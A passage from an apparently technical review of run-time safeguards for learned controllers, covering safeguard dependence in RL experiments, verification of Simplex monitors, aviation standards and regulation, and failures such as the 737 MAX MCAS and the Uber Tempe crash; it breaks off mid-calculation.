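A controller depends on its safeguard if it works safely and successfully with the safeguard but not without it. To test for this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation. The ten controllers for each configuration differed only in their random numbers. After training, each controller was tested 100 times. The table gives some results for PPO with Simplex safeguards. The penalty was a small loss of reward whenever the safeguard intervened during training.

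| Task | How the monitor checks safety | Penalty | Success with safeguard | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Simulated recovery | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Simulated recovery | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Simulated recovery | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Simulated recovery | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Simulated recovery | No | 50% | 44% |
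| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Simulated recovery | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Precomputed safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Precomputed safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learned controllers sometimes become dependent on the safeguard. They attribute this partly to chance, because controllers trained with the same configuration differed. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

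Success rates can also hide a controller's dependence on the safeguard. In the last pair of rows, switching off the safeguard hardly changed how often the spacecraft docked, but the controllers trained without a penalty then broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Those trained with the penalty had learned to obey the limits themselves. They took three times as long to dock, but broke a speed limit in only about one of the 703 steps in an average run.

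Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a Simplex safeguard produced better controllers than training with a safety filter. They attribute this to Simplex intervening only at the last moment, which leaves the learner more room to explore. Controllers trained with SAC depended less on the safeguard, but the evidence for this is weak in the docking tasks. In 2D docking with a precomputed safe set, SAC controllers succeeded in fewer than 6 per cent of tests in every configuration, perhaps because the rewards had been chosen for PPO.

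The most effective configuration overall used no safeguard in training and penalised violations of the safety rules. Developers can do this in simulation but not on hardware that a violation would destroy. If exploration has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a safeguard and a penalty. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing the safeguard and its penalty together made controllers worse on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. It's unclear which of the two had helped.

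### Drones in a maze

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, used a simulated drone flying through narrow mazes to test dependence on the safeguard. Their network learned by imitating a conventional controller instead of by trial and error. The controller had a map, while the network had only laser distance readings, the drone's velocity and directions to the next waypoint. A filter corrected any acceleration that could take the drone out of the free space around its route.

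The team trained one set of networks with the filter attached and another without it, then flew each set with and without the filter. Each figure below is the number of flights, out of 108, that reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter removed | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained without filter, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
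| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Networks trained with the filter depended on it, since removing it led to 24 to 36 fewer arrivals. Only six of the 324 flights without it hit a wall, all at the same bend and all with networks from one training run. The other failed flights ran out of time. The networks probably depended on the filter because training mainly compared the filter's output with the expert's command and gave the network's own request only a tenth of the weight.

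Training with the filter improved flight with the filter only when examples were scarce. With 10,000 examples, a filter added after training sometimes stopped the drone at a bend. The laser readings and waypoint then stayed the same, so the network gave the same command and the filter reduced it to zero again. With more examples, adding the filter after training worked slightly better than training with it.

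No filtered flight in the table hit a wall. In 1,296 flights through 72 other mazes, the networks trained on 10,000 examples without the filter hit a wall 18 times. Adding the filter prevented all of these collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal. Even when the networks were trained on the full set of examples, the filter corrected about two fifths of their requests, mostly because they were slightly outside the permitted range.

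### Keeping the filter or training it away

A learned controller's dependence on its safeguard matters less if the safeguard always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping it on need not reduce final performance. The theorem assumes that the same filter operates during training and use, and that it changes a command only if the command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Under these assumptions, the best controller with the filter earns as much reward as the best safe controller of any kind.

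Few real filters are that permissive, because engineers usually have to settle for a smaller safe set. The theorem also allows a controller to depend completely on the filter. With the filter on, an unsafe request earns the same reward as its correction, so a controller that constantly makes unsafe requests can still be optimal. Each of those requests is another chance for an imperfect safeguard to fail. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, and argues that controllers trained this way learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. The filter in its main example is partly learned, so it lacks the independent verification that Simplex requires.

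Some developers want to remove the filter because it is too slow. A central filter for 20 robots sharing a space needs every robot's position and request. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while a network alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

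When the filter was switched off, SAC controllers trained with it collided in 98 per cent of episodes. Action aliasing had made unsafe requests seem good, and the training data contained hardly any near-collisions because the filter had prevented them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained on the corrected commands, but added artificial states in which robots were about to collide, each labelled with the filter's output. Phan and colleagues' corrected data had lacked such examples.

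The team also proved a limit on the damage if the network imitates the filter imperfectly. Suppose that h is the distance left before a robot enters its safety margin, and that the network lets h shrink faster than the filter would by at most ν:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ν.

If h starts at or above zero, it never falls below −ν/α, because the right-hand side is zero at that value. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, a robot can go at most 5 centimetres into its margin, however long it runs. This bound applies to robots that can change velocity instantly, and someone must still show that ν stays small in the states the robots will meet.

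In simulation, networks that sensed only nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. By the formula for test records, that gives a 90 per cent chance of no collisions in another 200 episodes. Networks given the full scene collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes. The method greatly reduces the need for the filter, but once the filter is removed, the safety case again depends on one particular network.

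### Correcting the readings instead of the commands

A safeguard usually corrects the controller's commands, but it can also correct the observations the controller receives. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, a July 2026 study of small drones with unreliable satellite navigation, calls these methods action filtering and observation filtering.

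The simulated airspace had about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a network commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near midair collision. The network was trained with accurate positions, and near midair collisions almost never happened when the readings were good.

The researchers then shifted the readings by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, in whichever direction best hid the danger. Both safeguards used a worst-case estimate, which placed each drone 42 metres closer to the other when the assumed error was 70 per cent of the maximum. Two drones 200 metres apart along one axis would therefore be treated as 116 metres apart.

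The action filter used this worst case to test each of the three commands against a formula combining distance and closing speed. If the network's choice failed, the filter picked the nearest command that passed. The filter brought no measurable gain, even at its most cautious setting, where it overrode nearly every command when the readings were good. A passing command was almost always available, so a shortage of them wasn't the cause.

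The observation filter gave the network the worst-case traffic as if it were the true traffic, and did not change the network's command. The table shows near midair collisions per episode, with 100 episodes for each setting.

| Degradation of the readings | Original readings | Corrected readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
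| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average fell by 90 per cent, but when the readings were good the correction raised near collisions from two to about eight in 100 episodes. The assumed error also has to be about right. At 10 per cent of the maximum it was too small to help much, and at 100 per cent it caused extra near collisions when the readings were good.

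The researchers attribute this to the action filter interrupting manoeuvres the network had learned. For instance, a drone might need to accelerate briefly to clear a crossing, and a filter that looks only one second ahead could block the acceleration and leave the drone in the way. In support of this explanation, giving more weight to closing speed made the action filter intervene in harmless encounters, and at the highest weight it did worse than no filter. The same change made little difference to the observation filter.

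This result doesn't show that action filters are generally ineffective, because this filter's formula was designed by hand and added after training, and the filter had only three coarse commands to choose from. The study cites work in which researchers successfully trained the safety function and controller together. Observation filtering should transfer best to controllers that already handle danger well and whose main problem is bad data.

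Unlike observation filtering, action filtering can also provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network, which a regulator may require. But the guarantee is useful only if the formula and error limits behind it are sound. In these simulations, adding the action filter left the number of near collisions about the same.

### Adaptive controllers that wind themselves up

Some controllers keep adjusting while they operate. An adaptive flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with a reference model of how it should respond. The controller treats any gap as an error in its estimates of the aerodynamic forces and changes those estimates until the gap closes.

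A safety filter can disrupt this process. Suppose the filter reduces a roll command to keep the aircraft within its bank limit. The aircraft then rolls less than the reference model predicts, so the adaptive part commands more roll, which the filter removes again. The adaptive part's estimates keep growing even though nothing was wrong with them.

Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, prevent this by including the filter's correction in the reference model. In simplified form, the aircraft's tracking error e changes as

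de/dt = −Ke + a + Δ − v.

Here −Ke is the conventional controller's correction, a is the adaptive correction, Δ is the effect of unknown forces, and v is the effect of whatever the filter removed. The usual reference model is dm/dt = −Km, so the gap r = e − m changes as

dr/dt = −Kr + a + Δ − v.

To close the gap, the adaptive part has to make a equal to v − Δ, which puts back exactly what the filter took out. If designers subtract v from the reference model as well, the two v terms cancel:

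dr/dt = −Kr + a + Δ.

The adaptive part then responds only to the unknown forces. Engineers developed this method, called pseudo control hedging, for the similar problem of control surfaces reaching the end of their travel.

Raguse and colleagues used a trained network to decide how quickly the estimates should change. In a simulated flight, the outer controller twice commanded manoeuvres that would have exceeded the aircraft's 30-degree limits on roll and pitch. Without hedging, the estimates rose to their permitted maximum, which could have made the aircraft less stable. Hedging prevented this build-up while the filter enforced the limits. The paper shows only one representative flight, but the cancellation follows from the equations.

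### Retraining after each takeover

In the original Simplex architecture, a rejected controller stayed off until somebody switched it back on. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex uses the takeover to retrain the network:

1. When the network issues a command from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over. The rejected command goes into the training data with a large penalty.
2. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing commands that the machine doesn't carry out. A simulation works out what each would have done over the next step, and the training program updates the network.
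3. The network regains control once the machine is far enough from danger, or once a simulation shows that the network would not soon trigger another takeover.

The team tested this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. After this retraining, the network would have triggered a takeover in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and the rover reached the target in 970, up from 865. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped much less. The difference is probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the rover meets. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller in a new field.

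A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so the backup turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. It triggered a takeover in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Neural Simplex learns about unsafe commands by simulating them instead of carrying them out, so what it learns is only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulation underestimates a patient's response to insulin, the retrained network will have the same error. The safeguard also has to stay on after retraining, because it still took over eight times on the rover.

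### What a software update changes

An update replaces the primary controller, but the safeguard's proof normally still holds. Oh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect filter, the machine stays in the safe set under any sequence of controllers that training produces.

Findeisen and colleagues tested an extreme case, updating partly trained networks while a simulated drone was flying. About two thirds of the requested accelerations were outside the filter's limits, but every acceleration the drone carried out stayed within them. Without the filter, the drone hit a wall in nearly every flight.

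The proof doesn't cover how often the safeguard will have to act. If the new network needs 100 times as many interventions as the old one, the same imperfect safeguard will fail about 100 times as often.

Interventions happen much more often than accidents, so developers can estimate their rate from fewer hours of operation. If a new network needs an intervention about every ten hours, 1,000 hours will produce around 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 per cent. Developers can collect those hours across several machines, or in simulation first.

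Operators also have to measure again how well the machine does its job, because checking only for collisions can miss a difference in performance. In the maze experiment with 10,000 examples, both sets of networks used the same filter and avoided every wall, but one set reached the goal 102 times and the other only 60.

| Evidence gathered for the old controller | After the update |
|---|---|
| Proof of the safeguard | Still valid if the machine, sensors and timing have not changed |
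| Rate of interventions | Measure again |
| Performance with the safeguard on | Measure again |
| Tests of a monitor trained on the old network's mistakes | Retrain the monitor and repeat the tests |
| Safety tests that relied on the network itself, as in observation filtering | Repeat in full |

An update can also invalidate the proof indirectly. If the new software lets a car drive faster than before, the car may no longer be able to stop within its sensor range. If the new software takes longer to run and shares a computer with the monitor, the monitor's check may finish too late.

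## Checking the safeguard and getting it approved

With a safeguard in place, engineers must verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller instead of the learned component. If one of these fails when it is needed, usually nothing else will prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Adding more safeguards to check the first helps only if the last one is simple enough to verify by conventional means. Engineers can verify the algorithm or the software that implements it, but a proof of the algorithm alone does not rule out programming errors.

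### Stating the rule and proving it

Engineers start with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "the car must stop before the wall", and turn it into a formula with only one possible reading. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of this step, called specification, as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. Later steps won't catch a mistake made here, because the proof will establish the wrong property.

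Engineers next prove that the monitor and the switching logic enforce the formula. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did this at NASA with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. They left the workings of the learned controller undefined and assumed that the monitor checks its condition at least once every τ seconds. They then proved that any Simplex system of this kind obeys its safety rule if three statements are true:

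1. At the start, the system is safe, and either it passes the monitor's check or the backup can take over successfully.
2. From any safe state that passes the check, the untrusted controller cannot break the rule before the next check, and if that check fails, the backup can still take over successfully.
3. Once the backup has taken over from such a state, it keeps the system within the rule for as long as it runs.

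The learned controller appears only in the second statement, and only through physical limits such as top speed. A team with a new drone can reuse the general proof and prove just these three statements for its own drone. If the design hands control back, the team must also prove a fourth statement, that the system already passes the monitor's check whenever the safeguard releases control.

In one of the NASA examples, a drone has to stay more than a distance D behind another. Both fly between the same minimum and maximum speeds, which differ by V, and the follower can brake at a rate A. At worst, the follower closes the gap at speed V until the next check and then brakes, so the monitor should demand a gap of at least

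D + Vτ + V²/2A.

The formula in the paper simplifies instead to

D + V²/2A − Aτ²/2,

which would permit a smaller gap the less often the monitor checked. With V = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, the follower needs 15 metres on top of D, but the printed formula gives it only about 9.4.

Slagel and colleagues also report that they found, through the proof, a limit on the time between checks, τ ≤ V/A. The printed allowance falls to zero at exactly that limit, and in this simple model the corrected formula needs no such limit. The files that the theorem prover checked may contain a different formula, but an engineer who copied the one in the paper would build an unsafe monitor. Somebody therefore has to compare the statement that the computer proved with the formula in the design and the code in the machine.

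### A small chain of assumptions and guarantees

A whole machine is usually too complicated to verify at once, so engineers verify its parts separately. For each part, they write down what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The results combine only if each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees or from the machine's operating conditions.

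An invented car with a top speed of 15 m/s, approaching a wall, needs only a short chain.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Clean lens, no fog | A reading every 0.05 s, correct to within 1 m |
| Monitor | Readings as the sensor guarantees them | An alarm within 0.05 s of any reading below 29.5 m |
| Switch | An alarm from the monitor | A braking command within another 0.05 s, which the primary controller cannot cancel |
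| Brakes | A braking command, a dry road | At least 5 m/s² of braking after no more than 0.25 s |

The car may travel for 0.05 seconds before the next reading, so the longest total delay is 0.4 seconds. In that time it covers 6 metres, and it needs another 22.5 metres to stop. Adding a metre for the sensor's error gives the threshold of 29.5 metres. If the car starts farther away than that, it stops before the wall. The remaining assumptions concern the lens, the fog and the road, and the operator has to make sure they hold.

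The chain also shows what a change affects. Suppose a software update slows the monitor's alarm from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. The car covers another 1.5 metres before braking and can hit the wall at 3.9 m/s. The evidence for the sensor, the switch and the brakes is still valid, so the engineers only have to restore the monitor's guarantee or move its threshold.

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues combined whole safeguards in a similar way. They used their programming framework for robots to give a surveillance drone separate safeguards for its route planner, low-level flight controls and battery. Each safeguard has its own rule to enforce, and they proved that the drone obeys all three rules if each safeguard does so and no two control the same output. The framework also generates the monitor's switching code, which removes one opportunity for human error. The proof doesn't cover the harder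 case in which one safeguard can do its job only if another switches to its backup at the same time.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see whether the safeguard handles them. Desai and colleagues put bugs into the drone's route planner so that some of its routes ran into obstacles, and wrapped the planner in a safeguard that had to catch those routes.

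They also tested the complete drone software in 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The backups took control 109 times and prevented possible failures, while the unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had correctly switched to the backup, but the computer had not run it in time.

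The proof assumed that every program would run on schedule, but the ordinary operating system used in the test didn't guarantee this, so these crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes, but they had not yet tried one. Testing the whole system showed that the assumption was false, which a proof about the parts could not have shown.

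Fault injection also makes it practical to measure how often a safeguard fails. Suppose engineers want to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the machine needs it. About 30,000 demands without a failure would be good evidence, because a safeguard that failed once in 10,000 would get through that many only about 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

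If the learned component misbehaves once in 1,000 hours, 30,000 demands on the safeguard would take 30 million hours to occur naturally. A simulation that injects one fault a minute produces them in 500 hours.

The result applies only to faults like the injected ones. Injecting faults only into the primary controller also doesn't test what happens when something disables the controller and the safeguard together. To test that, the team has to freeze a sensor that both use, interrupt their power supply or overload a computer they share.

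### One cause, two failures

Some invented figures show how much shared causes matter. A learned component misbehaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its safeguard fails on one demand in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, accidents happen at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one in ten million hours.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the misbehaviours have a common cause, which also disables the safeguard. For example, both may depend on one satellite receiver, which sometimes gives a wrong position. These cases alone produce accidents at a rate of

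10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 100 times higher. A fleet that flies three million hours a year would have an accident about every three years in the first case, and 30 a year in the second.

In general, if the component misbehaves at a rate m, a fraction c of its misbehaviours also disable the safeguard, and the safeguard otherwise fails on a fraction p of demands, the accident rate is

m × [c + (1 − c)p].

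The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Design | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| Original figures, with 1 per cent common causes | 10.1 |
| Safeguard otherwise fails ten times less often | 10.0 |
| Learned component misbehaves half as often | 5.0 |
| Common causes cut to 0.1 per cent | 1.1 |
| Common causes cut to 0.01 per cent | 0.2 |

Improving the monitor hardly helps, even if it never misses a danger while working. Independence matters more as long as c is larger than p. Once the two are about equal, improving the monitor becomes worthwhile again. Even without common causes, 10⁻⁷ per hour is 100 times the rate commercial aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

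Testing in service is a poor way to measure c. At one misbehaviour in 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of operation would produce about 100 misbehaviours. If 1 per cent of misbehaviours disabled the safeguard, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of those 100 did. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the design. Engineers trace everything that the learned component and the safeguard both depend on, including power, clocks, processors, sensors, maps and shared software, and work out what happens if each one fails. They should also consider bad weather and mistakes by a maintenance crew that services both systems.

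### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to build a safeguard for an aircraft. Besides the monitor, switch and recovery function, its design includes an *input manager*, which checks the data the safeguard uses.

The standard divides both data and functions into assured and unassured. A function is assured if there is enough evidence that its developers worked to an acceptable level of rigour. The monitor and the recovery function may not use unassured data directly. The input manager first has to check it in two ways:

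- *Data conditioning* removes, corrects or marks values that cannot be valid. A computer may store a compass heading as a number that could run into the billions, but only headings from 0 to 360 degrees make sense.
- *Dynamic consistency checking* compares independent measurements, such as an aircraft's position and speed, with a known model of how they should behave together.

If the monitor watches the learned component's output, that output must pass through the input manager too. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the 2021 edition, wrote that the working group was still debating this point during balloting. The input manager's checks are good at catching impossible values but can miss plausible errors. For example, if a faulty receiver reports a slowly drifting position and a speed that matches the drift, both values may pass.

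Nagarajan and colleagues state that the safeguard must have the same assurance level as the function it bounds. If the function requires level A, the most demanding, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The published standard leads to much the same result less directly. Designers assess the harm that a failure of the learned function could cause, and its severity determines the level the safeguard needs. This is reasonable, because nobody has shown that the learned function is reliable, and the safeguard may be all that prevents the harm. The learned function itself doesn't have to meet the level, which is the main attraction for manufacturers.

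A standards catalogue lists ASTM's 2021 edition as the published version. ASTM approved it in July 2021 and published it that November, keeping the basic design of the 2017 edition. Its title drops the words "flight" and "unmanned", although the drafters still had mainly unmanned aircraft in mind. They aimed to add guidance on monitors and more worked examples, and to let designers choose how to meet the requirements. The 2021 edition also covers designs with several monitors, in which an *arbitrator* resolves conflicting recommendations. It allows manufacturers to upgrade the learned function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

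The standard's 32 numbered requirements include measuring every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery, using the system only within its coverage, and detecting failures in the safeguard itself. The standard recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against chatter. It also advises designers not to substitute a safeguard for good design of the learned function.

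The standard recommends keeping parts separate, but none of its numbered requirements directly limits common causes. Given the arithmetic above, this is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the standard alone. Designers have to fill it through the wider safety assessment of the aircraft, which the standard leaves to other guidelines.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who has to judge a safeguard needs evidence on at least six points.

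| Subject | What to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The operating conditions in which engineers have verified both a monitor and a recovery, and how the machine stays within them | A list of conditions in which the learned component performed well |
| Response time | The longest time from a sensor reading to a completed recovery, on the machine's own computer | An average, or a time measured on a faster computer |
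| False alarms | The number per hour of ordinary operation, and the harm each could do | The percentage of individual checks that were correct |
| Missed detections | The share of dangers missed, for each kind of injected fault | Tests with one kind of fault |
| Interventions | The number per hour with the current software | Figures from before the last update |
| Independence | Everything the learned component and the safeguard share, and the effect of losing each item | A statement that they run separate programs |

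The assessor should read these figures together. If the safeguard in the hypothetical calculation had to act once every 10 hours instead of once every 1,000, the accident rate would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, even without a common cause of failure.

The assessor also needs a list of the assumptions behind each proof, with the name of whoever is responsible for keeping each one true. In the car example, the sensor's manufacturer can't keep the lens clean, so the operator's maintenance instructions have to include cleaning it.

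Some of the evidence can only come after the machine enters service. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking how operators will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. It also suggests asking what documents and test evidence the authority needs to see, and which parts need independent assessment.

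### What regulators accept in late 2026

EASA has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft, but its detailed specifications are still proposals. It classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention during operation.

| Document | Status | Scope |
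|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Levels 1 and 2, without reinforcement learning |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 (June 2026) | Proposed guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published voluntary standard | Safeguards for unassured functions in aircraft |
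| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Cars that steer themselves within a lane |
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | Adopted, taking effect in January 2027 | Fully driverless vehicles |

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, although its obligations apply in stages. In response, EASA wrote a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second notice, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

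A manufacturer can apply without waiting for all this. EASA has already used its first two concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. But these papers cover systems that support people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. For a network trained by reinforcement learning to fly an aircraft by itself, the relevant European guidance is the draft that EASA released for comment in June 2026.

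EASA's framework also requires developers to show how they selected and labelled the learned component's data, how well the model copes with unfamiliar inputs and how people will oversee it. EASA holds that a trained model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and the way it learned, so a safeguard would not excuse a manufacturer from examining the network. It could still reduce the work, because EASA wants the effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes real-time monitoring as part of the framework, along with a separate block on reducing the remaining safety risk.

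In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also writes special conditions when its existing rules don't fit a new feature. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports one such proposal from October 2026. It deals with the runway distance the jet needs, allowing for variations in the speed at which its nose lifts. The proposal illustrates the procedure for novel automation, not a policy on machine learning. The FAA's general position is in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which sets out principles and plans rather than certification requirements. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in service.

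ISO 26262, the established functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also published in 2024, discusses AI in safety functions of all kinds, including those of machinery. It describes switching away from an AI component, as Simplex does, and keeping the component's output within safe limits, as the safety filter does. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

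The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers of industrial robots therefore have a practical reason to use machine learning in the primary controller but not in the safeguard.

### The case for and against this route to certification

Run-time assurance lets manufacturers use functions that lack the usual evidence. Besides neural networks, ASTM mentions components from the car industry, which may have a long record of reliable service but no paperwork that an aviation authority would accept. Run-time assurance also makes updates easier, and manufacturers don't have to treat the learned function entirely as a black box. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers receive partial credit for whatever evidence they have about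 it.

The approach is most convincing where a simple recovery limits the harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones that fly low over unpopulated land. If a drone crosses its geofence, the safeguard ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Losing the drone is expensive but unlikely to hurt anyone. The safeguard can therefore be much simpler than one that has to bring a passenger aircraft to a runway.

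Another example, from an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot for light aircraft that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. The pilot is a second backup that doesn't depend on the autopilot's software. That makes the design easier to accept than the same autopilot in an aircraft with nobody on board, although the pilot has to notice the problem in time.

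The main objection to run-time assurance is that the manufacturer still has to do the hard work. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer needs a monitor and a recovery function of the highest assurance level, and evidence that they share almost no causes of failure with the learned component. If the recovery function has to fly a full approach and landing, it may be nearly as complex as the conventional autopilot that the network was meant to replace. The manufacturer then pays for both the recovery function and the network, and the network has to perform well enough to justify the cost.

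Approval is also uncertain. When ASTM published F3269-21, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, and a manufacturer that follows the standard still has to persuade the authority. EASA's proposals point towards requiring evidence about the network as well as the safeguard. A manufacturer that collected evidence only about the safeguard might be unable to get its aircraft certified in Europe, even if the aircraft is well protected.

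A manufacturer should therefore agree early with the authority on how much credit the safeguard will receive. EASA recommends informal technical discussions at this stage to avoid late surprises, and a disagreement about independence is much easier to settle before anyone has chosen the sensors and computers.

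## How run-time safeguards have failed

Between 2018 and 2025, safeguards in deployed systems acted on false data, failed to act when they should have, injured someone during a recovery, proved too weak, and stopped too many machines at once. None of the five systems was built to a run-time assurance standard, but each had some kind of monitor and a corrective action that people relied on. Three contained learned components.

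### Acting on false data

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS, which had no learned component. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots were the primary controller, and MCAS was both the monitor and the corrective action.

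The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. An early version acted only when both the angle of attack and the g load were high. Boeing dropped the g-load condition when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, and raised the limit on a single stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim software, pushed the nose down. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, jumped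 to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. That crash killed 157 people.

A limit on plausible values could have caught the Ethiopian reading, because no airliner takes off at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, but it might well have missed the Lion Air error. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed both errors. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but MCAS could have been turned off whenever they disagreed, because the aircraft could fly without it. Auto GCAS likewise deactivates when its supporting data is faulty. Boeing's revised MCAS stays off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

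Boeing accepted a single sensor in its safety assessment because it assumed that pilots would respond to a wrong activation within about three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at up to 0.27 degrees a second, so in three seconds it would move it about 0.8 degrees, a third of the full amount. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A faulty sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the real crews had to interpret several alarms at once. A proper test of the assumption would have injected the fault at the sensor, let its effects spread through the whole aircraft, and timed ordinary crews' responses.

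### Suppressed or disabled action

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her well before the impact, but according to the NTSB's investigation, its software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand. The software then did nothing for a second because Uber had programmed a delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator until the delay ended. By then the crash was unavoidable, and in that case the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gently.

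At 43 mph (19.2 m/s), the car was about 23 metres away when the software recognised the danger. Stopping at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed, would have taken 26.4 metres. Even immediate braking would therefore have failed to prevent the collision, but it would have cut the speed at impact to

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 m/s,

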